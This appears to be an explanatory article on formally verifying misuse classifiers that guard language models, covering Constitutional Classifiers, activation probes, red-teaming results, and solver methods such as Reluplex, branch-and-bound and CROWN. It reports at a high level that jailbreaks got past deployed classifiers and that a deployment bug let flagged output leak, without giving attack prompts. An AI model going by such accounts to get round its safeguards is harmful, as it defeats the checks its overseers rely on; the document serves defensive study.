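# Formal verification of learned misuse classifiers over text inputs

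## What a misuse classifier is and what a proof about one would say

A misuse classifier is a trained model that reads text entering or leaving an AI system and flags what it scores as harmful, so that the system can block it. Companies that sell access to large language models run these classifiers alongside them, mainly to withhold help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. They test the classifiers on collections of harmful and harmless texts, or pay people to try to evade them, and count the failures. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a program behaves as required on every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has thought of.

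### From text to a score

The classifier first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learned in training. A Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and in each layer a token's vector takes in information from the tokens around it. The vector for "shot" therefore comes out differently in a sentence about vaccines than in one about rifles. After the last layer the classifier keeps a single vector $x$ that stands for the whole text, and a final layer, the classification head, turns it into a score. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, write the head as

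$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text when $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

A misuse classifier can make two kinds of error: a false negative, where it passes a harmful text, and a false positive, where it blocks a harmless one. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines the false negative rate as the probability that a text passes given that it is harmful, and the false positive rate as the probability that the filter rejects a text given that it is safe. For a fixed model, raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

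Choosing a threshold requires a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, and developers sometimes write that judgement down. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind chose thresholds that minimise a weighted average of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The large weight on ordinary traffic makes sense because attacks are rare. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a classifier would wrongly block a thousand of every million harmless queries.

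### Classifiers in service

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that defines permitted and restricted subjects. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write thousands of example prompts and answers of both kinds, varied them by translation and paraphrase, and trained two classifiers on the result. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the guarded model's answer again after every token. The system cuts the answer off at the first token whose score passes the threshold.

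The classifiers were meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to reveal what its safeguards should withhold, and especially universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while false positives stayed under fixed limits, such as 5% of single-turn queries in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

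The paper became known for an earlier prototype, to which those figures do not apply. That prototype withstood more than 3,000 estimated hours of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, but it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the design in steps. They first replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. They then put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, so that the exchange classifier ran only on suspicious exchanges. In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers that the guarded model computes internally while it writes. The probe adds almost no compute because those numbers are already available. It sends about 5.5% of traffic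 on to a fine-tuned language model, and for those exchanges the final score combines the two outputs before the sigmoid, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the second classifier.

| System in the 2026 paper | Compute, with the first-generation design at 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-teaming queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
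| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the production system adds roughly 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic, and that its 0.05% refusal rate is an 87% drop from the 0.38% of 2025. The table suggests a smaller improvement. The first-generation design, as rebuilt by Anthropic for the comparison, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the final system does. The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces compute.

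Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly trained probes on the internal vectors of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. On test data, the probe they selected for further study wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.58% of short attack prompts. When they prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to act as the classifier, it also missed 8.58% and wrongly flagged 0.3%, but it cost more than 10,000 times as much. These error rates come from research probes on deliberately difficult test sets, so they are weak evidence of how often the deployed probes fail.

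Systems also differ in how they handle flagged requests. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that flagged almost every biology question, and flagged requests went to Opus 5, a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests, but gives no matching figure for harmful requests missed. Even after retraining, Anthropic deliberately has the classifier block some requests that are very probably harmless, as a "safety margin". Policy changes also affect which requests count as misuse. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the drop to a decision to let users search for software vulnerabilities.

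Some filters have no fixed categories. The models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) read a policy supplied by the customer and reason in text before giving a label. This makes them easy to adapt, though OpenAI acknowledges in its longer technical report that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. They are also hard to prove things about, because the label depends on a chain of reasoning that the model generates first. Verification research deals almost entirely with simpler classifiers, in which a fixed model produces a score that is compared with a threshold.

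### What testing leaves open

Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme sent 569,000 red-teaming queries to the two-stage cascade in the table. They found five high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They found no universal jailbreak, which would have got it to answer all eight. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

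The production system has a better record, with one high-risk vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. But a rate based on one event is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the rate for the first-generation design. The interval also holds only if future attempts resemble past ones, which attackers try to avoid.

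Kezins and colleagues make the general objection that red-teaming can show that the attacks people tried have failed, but not whether others would succeed. More testing narrows this gap slowly because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of only ten tokens, and real prompts run to thousands of tokens.

Testing has an advantage over a proof about the classifier because it exercises the whole system that users meet. While participants were attacking the early prototype that Sharma and colleagues describe, an error in the deployment code let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. This error made one report look like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had worked, so a proof of its correctness would have been valid but would not have revealed the error.

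### The vocabulary of a proof

A proof starts from a specification, a formal statement of a set of inputs and of what the output must be on all of them. For a misuse classifier the simplest specification takes a set $R$ of harmful inputs and requires a flag on every one:

$$\text{for all } x \in R: \quad f(x) > \tau$$

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute such a statement for a given model. It usually searches for a counterexample, an $x$ in $R$ with $f(x) \le \tau$. Many verifiers hand this search to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula, for example one over real numbers, has a solution. Newcomers tend to read the answers backwards. SAT (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, so the specification is false. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no counterexample exists, so the specification holds on all of $R$.

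Suppose a toy classifier's final vector has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, its score is $\sigma(2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5)$, and its threshold is 0.7. Let $R$ be the rectangle in which $x_1$ lies between 1 and 2 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The score is lowest where $x_1$ is smallest and $x_2$ is largest, at the corner (1, 1), where it is $\sigma(1.5)$, or about 0.82. Every other point in $R$ scores higher, so this one calculation shows that none of the infinitely many points in $R$ scores below the threshold, and the answer is UNSAT.

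If $x_2$ can instead go up to 1.8, the score at the new corner (1, 1.8) is $\sigma(0.7)$, about 0.67, which is below the threshold. The answer is then SAT, with that corner as a counterexample. The failing points fill only about 0.3% of the rectangle, so a tester who drew a hundred points at random would find no failures about three times in four.

Real classifiers have thousands of dimensions and many layers of nonlinear arithmetic, so no one can find the worst point by inspection. Verifiers therefore differ in what they can guarantee. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. An unsound verifier cannot provide guarantees, even if it is usually right. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the specification. A sound but incomplete verifier may return no verdict, which is not evidence against the classifier, because the specification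 may be true and the method too coarse to prove it.

### What a proof about a classifier needs

Every proof about a misuse classifier needs a mathematical description of the model, a set of inputs, and a required output. The required output is the easiest of the three to specify. Harmful texts must score above the threshold and harmless texts below it. If the classifier scores an answer token by token, the score for a harmful answer must rise above the threshold before the harmful material has been output.

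Formally modeling the system is harder in practice than in principle. A trained network is already a formula, though a very long one, and its weights stay fixed until the next retraining. The difficulty depends on how much of the deployed system the formula has to cover. In Anthropic's production system, the first stage is a probe that reads the internal activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A proof that ran from the user's text to the probe's decision would have to cover the computation inside Claude that produces those activations. A proof about the probe alone is far easier, but its inputs are vectors, and someone has to show which texts produce them.

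For text, the set of inputs is the hardest of the three to supply. In image recognition, a verifier can take a photograph and allow every pixel to change by a small amount. The resulting set is exactly defined, and its pictures look the same to a person. Text has no equivalent small change, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence, while two requests for the same thing may have no words in common. There is also no formula for "harmful". Anthropic's constitution gives categories such as "purifying restricted chemicals", which a human reader can apply to most cases but a solver cannot apply at all.

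Researchers choose sets of inputs that they can define exactly, such as all the texts that a few spelling changes can produce from a given sentence or, as in the work of Kezins and colleagues, a box of vectors drawn around the embeddings of known harmful prompts. Each choice makes a statement provable but loses some meaning. For boxes of vectors, this loss is called the embedding gap, which is the mismatch between the region that a verifier has checked and the sentences that the region is supposed to represent.

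## How a solver decides a property of a neural network

### From a network to a formula

Checking one corner of the region was enough for the toy classifier because its score depends on a single weighted sum. In a network with hidden layers, the lowest score can lie anywhere in the region, because the network passes the result of each weighted sum through a fixed nonlinear function, called an activation function, before the next layer uses it.

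Most verification research deals with one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). When its input is positive, a ReLU is active and returns that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and returns 0. Both cases are linear, so fixing which units are active reduces the whole network to one weighted sum.

A solver receives the network as a list of constraints. Each weighted sum becomes a linear equation, and each ReLU becomes a choice between its two cases. The input region becomes a lower and an upper limit on every input. The user then adds the negation of the property, so any solution to the whole list is a counterexample.

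Take a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad s = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5$$

The property to prove is that $s > 0$ whenever $x_1$ is between 0.8 and 1 and $x_2$ is between 0 and 0.5. In a misuse classifier, $s$ would be the input to the final sigmoid. The sigmoid always increases and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so $s > 0$ means the classifier's score exceeds a threshold of 0.5. For a threshold of 0.7, the property would be $s > \ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. With either threshold, the solver doesn't have to represent the sigmoid.

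With $z_1$ and $z_2$ as the inputs to the two ReLUs, the solver looks for numbers that satisfy all of these constraints at once:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&0.8 \le x_1 \le 1, \qquad 0 \le x_2 \le 0.5 \\
&z_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1 \\
&(z_1 \ge 0 \text{ and } h_1 = z_1) \ \text{ or } \ (z_1 \le 0 \text{ and } h_1 = 0) \\
&(z_2 \ge 0 \text{ and } h_2 = z_2) \ \text{ or } \ (z_2 \le 0 \text{ and } h_2 = 0) \\
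&s = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5, \qquad s \le 0
\end{aligned}
$$

### The example worked through

The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries lower and upper limits through the network one operation at a time. The smallest possible value of $x_1 - x_2$ is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ and the largest is 1, while $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lies between $-0.2$ and 0.5. So $h_1$ lies between 0.3 and 1, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.5, and $s$ is at least $0.3 + 0 - 0.5 = -0.2$. Proving the property requires a lower bound above 0, so this bound neither proves nor disproves it.

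The bound is too low because it adds two worst cases that cannot occur together. The first unit reaches 0.3 only at $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, and at that point $h_2$ is also 0.3. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, without accounting for their shared inputs.

The intervals do show that $z_1$ is never negative, which means that the first ReLU is active throughout the region and $h_1 = z_1$. Only the second can go either way, which leaves two cases:

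- If $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $s = x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$. Since $x_2$ is at most $1 - x_1$, $s$ is at least $2x_1 - 1.5$, which is at least 0.1.
- If $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, then $h_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$. The two $x_2$ terms cancel, and $s = 2x_1 - 1.5$, which is again at least 0.1.

No input in the region gives $s \le 0$, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds.

The difficulty with this method is that a network with $n$ undecided ReLUs has up to $2^n$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs. Complete verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid visiting most of these cases.

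### Reluplex and Marabou

General-purpose SMT solvers accept the formula above, but they perform poorly on larger ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested four of them on eight simple queries about networks with 300 ReLUs, with a four-hour limit per query. Two solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the rest. Reluplex, the solver the paper introduces, solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds for each.

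Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts from a trial value for every variable and repairs one violated limit at a time. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU ($z$ and $h$ in the example) as separate variables. It lets them temporarily violate $h = \max(z, 0)$, then repairs those violations as well.

The example shows how such repairs can fail to converge. The solver starts with $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0$, which gives $z_1 = 0.8$ and $z_2 = -0.2$, and sets both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 0. Every linear constraint holds, but $h_1$ should equal 0.8. Raising it to 0.8 pushes $s$ to 0.3, above its limit of 0. Lowering $h_1$ to 0.5 brings $s$ back to 0, but the solver then has to raise $x_2$ to 0.3 so that $z_1$ also equals 0.5. Now $z_2$ is 0.1, so $h_2$ must rise to 0.1, which raises $s$ to 0.1. Two more rounds take $x_2$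 to its limit of 0.5 with $s$ still at 0.1.

When Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU several times (five in the published implementation), it splits on that ReLU and considers the active and inactive cases separately. In the example, both cases end in a contradiction. The active case, for instance, requires $x_1 \le 0.75$, but the region starts at $x_1 = 0.8$.

Two further techniques reduce the number of splits. Reluplex keeps deriving tighter limits on each variable from the limits on the others, and a ReLU whose input turns out to have a fixed sign needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened limits determined all the others. When a contradiction appears, the solver traces which split caused it and can undo several later splits in one step.

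Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and scores five possible manoeuvres. One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. The successful proofs took an average of 2.7 hours each and about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of the possible cases.

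Katz and a larger group released Reluplex's successor, Marabou, in 2019. Marabou also accepts other piecewise-linear functions, such as the maximum of several numbers, and it derives bounds by analysing the layers of the network as well as the individual equations. It can split a query into smaller ones and run them in parallel. Researchers have since used it on regions around sentences.

### Mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound

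Another way to encode a ReLU comes from mixed-integer programming (MIP), which minimises or maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that interval arithmetic has shown that $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. A variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1 then records whether the unit is active:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l(1 - a)$$

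With $a = 1$ these constraints force $h = z$, and with $a = 0$ they force $h = 0$ and $z \le 0$. The user then asks the solver for the smallest possible $s$ instead of whether a solution with $s \le 0$ exists.

A MIP solver begins by letting $a$ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the task into a linear program that it can solve quickly. Relaxing the constraint cannot raise the minimum, so if the relaxed minimum is above 0, the true one is too. In the example the relaxed minimum is 0.1, so the solver proves the property without splitting.

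Proving an upper limit on the same network takes more work. Suppose the user wants to show that $s$ stays below 0.6 on this region. The true maximum is 0.5, but the relaxed problem has a maximum of $9/14$, about 0.64, at the point $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ with $a = 2/7$. A real ReLU is either inactive ($a = 0$) or active ($a = 1$), so the solver tries each value separately. It finds a maximum of 0.5 in both cases, which proves that $s$ stays below 0.6.

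This procedure is a form of branch-and-bound, which most of today's strongest verifiers also use. The verifier keeps a list of regions still to prove, which at first holds only the original region, and repeats three steps:

1. Take a region from the list and compute a bound on the output over it. If the bound proves the property there, discard the region.
2. If it does not, run the network on some points in the region. If one of them violates the property, stop and report SAT.
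3. If none does, split the region in two and put both parts on the list.

When the list is empty, the answer is UNSAT. For a ReLU network, the procedure can always finish, at least in exact arithmetic, because there are finitely many units to split on and a linear program can solve each case exactly once all the units are fixed.

A verifier can also split the input region. In the example, interval arithmetic fails on the whole region but succeeds once the region is split into five pieces, one in which $x_2$ runs from 0 to 0.25 and four equal pieces that cover the rest. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu. It scales badly to the vectors that represent text, because halving the range of each of 30 inputs once gives about a billion pieces.

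The choice of bound matters as much as the choice of split. A tighter bound takes longer to compute but leaves fewer regions to split. Katz and colleagues found from Gurobi's logs that the solver finished quickly when the first linear program was enough and timed out when it had to branch.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network violate even a simple property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known algorithm always finds one, if one exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

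The difficulty arises because ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. In the classic NP-complete problem 3-SAT, the task is to make a list of clauses true together, where each clause joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". To turn this into a question about a network, let each variable $x_i$ range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" becomes

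$$c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big)$$

which is 0 if all three parts are false and 1 if at least one is true. The network also has to rule out values such as 0.5. The expression $x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$ does this, because it equals 0 when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and is positive in between. One output of the network adds up the clauses and another adds up these penalties. An input that makes every clause equal 1 with no penalty exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

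Verification researchers use networks of this kind to test their tools because the right answers are known in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 such networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 competing tools solved all 100.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a trained network can be much easier to verify than its size suggests. But according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), NP-completeness is why state-of-the-art verifiers usually give sound but incomplete results for large networks.

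### Bounds without splitting

An incomplete verifier computes one bound and stops. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats such verifiers as a separate family of methods, which run the network on an infinite set of inputs at once instead of solving constraints. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but its bounds usually grow looser with every layer.

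Linear relaxation keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. For a ReLU whose input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, it replaces the bent function with a straight line below it and another above it:

$$\alpha z \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), which separate research groups developed, both use lines of this kind. CROWN starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with whichever line gives a valid bound, until only the inputs remain. In the example, this gives

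$$s \ \ge\ (x_1 - x_2) + \alpha(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.5$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the smallest value of the right-hand side is $-0.2$, no better than interval arithmetic. With $\alpha = 1$ the $x_2$ terms cancel and the bound is 0.1, which proves the property. CROWN's usual rule sets $\alpha$ to 1 when $u$ is larger than $-l$, as it is here, and to 0 otherwise. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

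Zonotopes record the shared dependence in a different way. A zonotope is a centre plus a weighted sum of symbols that each range from $-1$ to 1. The example's inputs become $x_1 = 0.9 + 0.1\varepsilon_1$ and $x_2 = 0.25 + 0.25\varepsilon_2$, so that

$$z_1 = 0.65 + 0.1\varepsilon_1 - 0.25\varepsilon_2, \qquad z_2 = 0.15 + 0.1\varepsilon_1 + 0.25\varepsilon_2$$

Weighted sums introduce no error, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that the over-approximation comes from the ReLUs whose input can be either positive or negative. The method replaces each of these ReLUs with a linear function and adds a new symbol to cover the error. In this case, $h_2 = \tfrac{5}{7}z_2 + \tfrac{1}{14} + \tfrac{1}{14}\varepsilon_3$. The resulting lower bound on $s$ is $1/70$, which is just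 enough to prove the property.

| Method | Lower bound on $s$ | Upper bound on $s$ | Proves $s > 0$? | Proves $s < 0.6$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.2 | 1.0 | No | No |
| Linear relaxation, $\alpha = 0$ | −0.2 | 0.64 | No | No |
| Zonotope | 0.014 | 0.64 | Yes | No |
| Linear relaxation, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.1 | 0.64 | Yes | No |
| Splitting on the second ReLU | 0.1 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

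Every method in the table is sound because it computes a set that contains all the outputs the network can produce. The set may also contain outputs the network cannot produce, so Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025), in *SMLE*, call a test inconclusive when it finds a violation only in such an over-approximation.

Splitting helps more on some problems than on others. One entrant in the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples by gradient descent and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, with no splitting. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, while the leading tools proved 139. On a malware-detection benchmark it proved 120 of the 121 properties that the overall winner proved. Its results on the large image benchmarks look worse than they should, because those benchmarks exclude the cases that plain CROWN could prove.

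The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines both approaches. It computes linear bounds on a GPU and uses them inside branch-and-bound, adding the constraints from each split to the bound calculation. For smaller networks, it can also call a MIP solver.

### Softmax, GELU and products

The methods above give exact answers because a ReLU network is linear once the solver has fixed each unit as active or inactive. Transformers contain three operations that remain nonlinear even then.

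The first is softmax, which turns a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{x_k}}$$

When softmax is the last step of a classifier, a verifier can ignore it, since the class with the largest score $x_i$ also gets the largest probability. A Transformer also uses softmax inside every attention layer to decide how much each token takes from the others. Later layers depend on the exact attention weights, so the verifier has to handle the exponentials and division used to compute them.

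Many Transformers also use the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) instead of ReLU. It returns $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Its graph resembles ReLU's but has a smooth curve in place of the corner, so no finite set of straight pieces reproduces it.

The third operation is multiplication. An ordinary layer multiplies each variable by a learned weight, which is a constant, but attention multiplies two vectors that both depend on the text. The linear arithmetic that Reluplex uses allows a product only if at least one factor is a constant, so a solver of this type cannot express the formula.

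Some tools approximate activation functions. Song, Manino and colleagues (2021) observe in *QNNVerifier* that ReLU is the only common activation function that SMT can encode efficiently, because it needs a single if-then-else. Their tool replaces the others with look-up tables, and the sigmoid table is accurate to 0.002. The proof then applies to the network with the tables, so the user has to account for its difference from the original.

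Bound propagation adapts more easily, because it needs only linear functions that lie above and below the operation. For two numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, the product $xy$ is at least $x + y - 1$ and at least 0, and is at most $x$ and at most $y$. These bounds are loose. At $x = y = 0.5$ they allow anything from 0 to 0.5, while the true product is 0.25. Each attention layer contains many such products, so the errors accumulate. A verifier can split the range of a variable and bound the operation more tightly on each part, as α,β-CROWN does for general nonlinear functions, but no finite number of splits makes the operation exactly linear on every part. If a property holds by a very small margin, the search may take too long to be useful.

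### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP compares verifiers each year on common benchmarks, with a time limit for each query. In the main track in 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries, about 94%. The following results show that a network's number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify.

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Queries solved by α,β-CROWN |
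|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | One hidden layer, reads sentence vectors | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Six layers of ReLUs | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | Small image Transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Convolutional image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
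| VGGNet16 | Convolutional image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Solvers have improved greatly since Reluplex. Three tools solved every ACAS Xu query within a 116-second limit, including a property on which Reluplex had timed out, though on far more powerful hardware.

The difficulty of a query depends more on how many ReLUs can still take either sign than on how many the network has. Some of the 18 queries for the largest network, VGGNet16, allow changes to only a single pixel, and such a small change leaves most ReLUs with a fixed sign. Results on VGGNet16 are therefore a misleading guide to what solvers can handle. A benchmark of image classifiers trained to be easier to verify shows the limits better. Before the competition, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about these models, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The solver failed to finish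 about 5% of the queries overall and 14% of those for one model.

The image Transformers are the closest of these networks in design to a language model, but BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, has more than a thousand times as many parameters (about 110 million). The designers of the image Transformers cut the number of layers to two or three and replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 62% of the queries. The benchmark leaves out the cases that simple methods can prove, which lowers that figure.

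Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the Transformer queries, but this result should be treated with caution because an UNSAT answer usually comes with nothing to check. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample. The competition penalises a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed the queries for which they could find one. ACT came tenth overall and received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty, for a wrong answer or a missing or invalid counterexample. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose requiring solvers to produce a checkable proof with each UNSAT answer.

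Ladner and colleagues describe only one benchmark that comes from text, safeNLP. Marco Casadio and colleagues built it from two collections of sentences, one of users asking whether they are talking to a robot and the other of medical questions. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector, and a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs classifies the vector. For each query, the solver must decide whether the network gives the right class throughout a hyper-rectangle, a region with a lower and an upper limit in each of 30 dimensions, drawn around reworded versions of one sentence.

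Two tools answered all 1,080 queries within a limit of 20 seconds per query. They proved 418 and found counterexamples to the other 662. SuperSimple found the same number of counterexamples but proved only 161 of the 418, so splitting more than doubled the number of regions proved. The solver no longer limits verification for a classifier this small. But the verified network does not include Sentence-BERT, so the embedding gap remains, and a counterexample may not match any real sentence.

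## Writing a property that covers every input

Each query in the safeNLP benchmark covers a region around one known sentence. This is a local property, so it gives no guarantee for prompts outside the regions chosen in advance. A global property covers every input in the model's domain, so proving one would be much more useful to the operator of a misuse classifier. But nobody would want a classifier that satisfied the most obvious global property.

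### From one input to every pair

The standard local property is local robustness. Write $\mathrm{class}(x)$ for the classifier's verdict on $x$, flagged or passed. The classifier is locally robust at a given input $x_0$ if

$$\text{for all } x': \quad \|x' - x_0\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x_0)$$

Here $\|x' - x_0\|$ is the distance between the two inputs, usually the largest change in any one of their numbers, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance the property covers.

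Proving this for many inputs does not add up to a guarantee for all of them. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, point out that a finite set of small regions cannot practically cover a space with many dimensions, and that robustness in the regions someone has checked does not imply robustness elsewhere. The natural extension is to let both inputs vary:

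$$\text{for all } x, x': \quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(x) = \mathrm{class}(x')$$

### Why only a constant classifier satisfies it

Suppose a classifier flags input $a$ and passes input $b$. The straight line from $a$ to $b$ can be divided into steps no longer than $\varepsilon$. The classifier flags the start of the line and passes the end, so the two ends of at least one step get different verdicts, and that pair violates the property. This argument works for any such $a$ and $b$ and any $\varepsilon$, however small. Only classifiers that give every input the same verdict satisfy the property, as Boetius and Leue (2023) also observe in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*.

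Any text can become any other through a series of single-token replacements, insertions and deletions, in at most as many steps as the longer text has tokens. Most of the intermediate texts are gibberish, but the classifier still flags or passes each one. If it flags the first text and passes the last, at least one of the edits must change the verdict. So a classifier whose verdict never changes under a single-token edit must give every text the same verdict.

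With text, some of these flips are also correct. "How do I culture anthrax?" and "How do I culture yoghurt?" differ in one word, and a good classifier should flag the first and pass the second.

The argument holds only if a series of allowed edits can turn any text into any other. If the only allowed edits change the case of letters, texts fall into separate groups, and a classifier that converts its input to lower case before judging it satisfies the property without giving every text the same verdict. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) describe earlier work on fairness that relied on such groups, comparing two people only if their categorical features matched. They object that the verdict then cannot change within a group, however much the numerical features vary.

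### Exempting uncertain inputs

Athavale and colleagues instead exempt inputs on which the network is unsure. They define confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(x)$, as the highest probability that the network gives to any class, and require

$$\text{for all } x, x': \quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{conf}(x) > \kappa \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(x) = \mathrm{class}(x')$$

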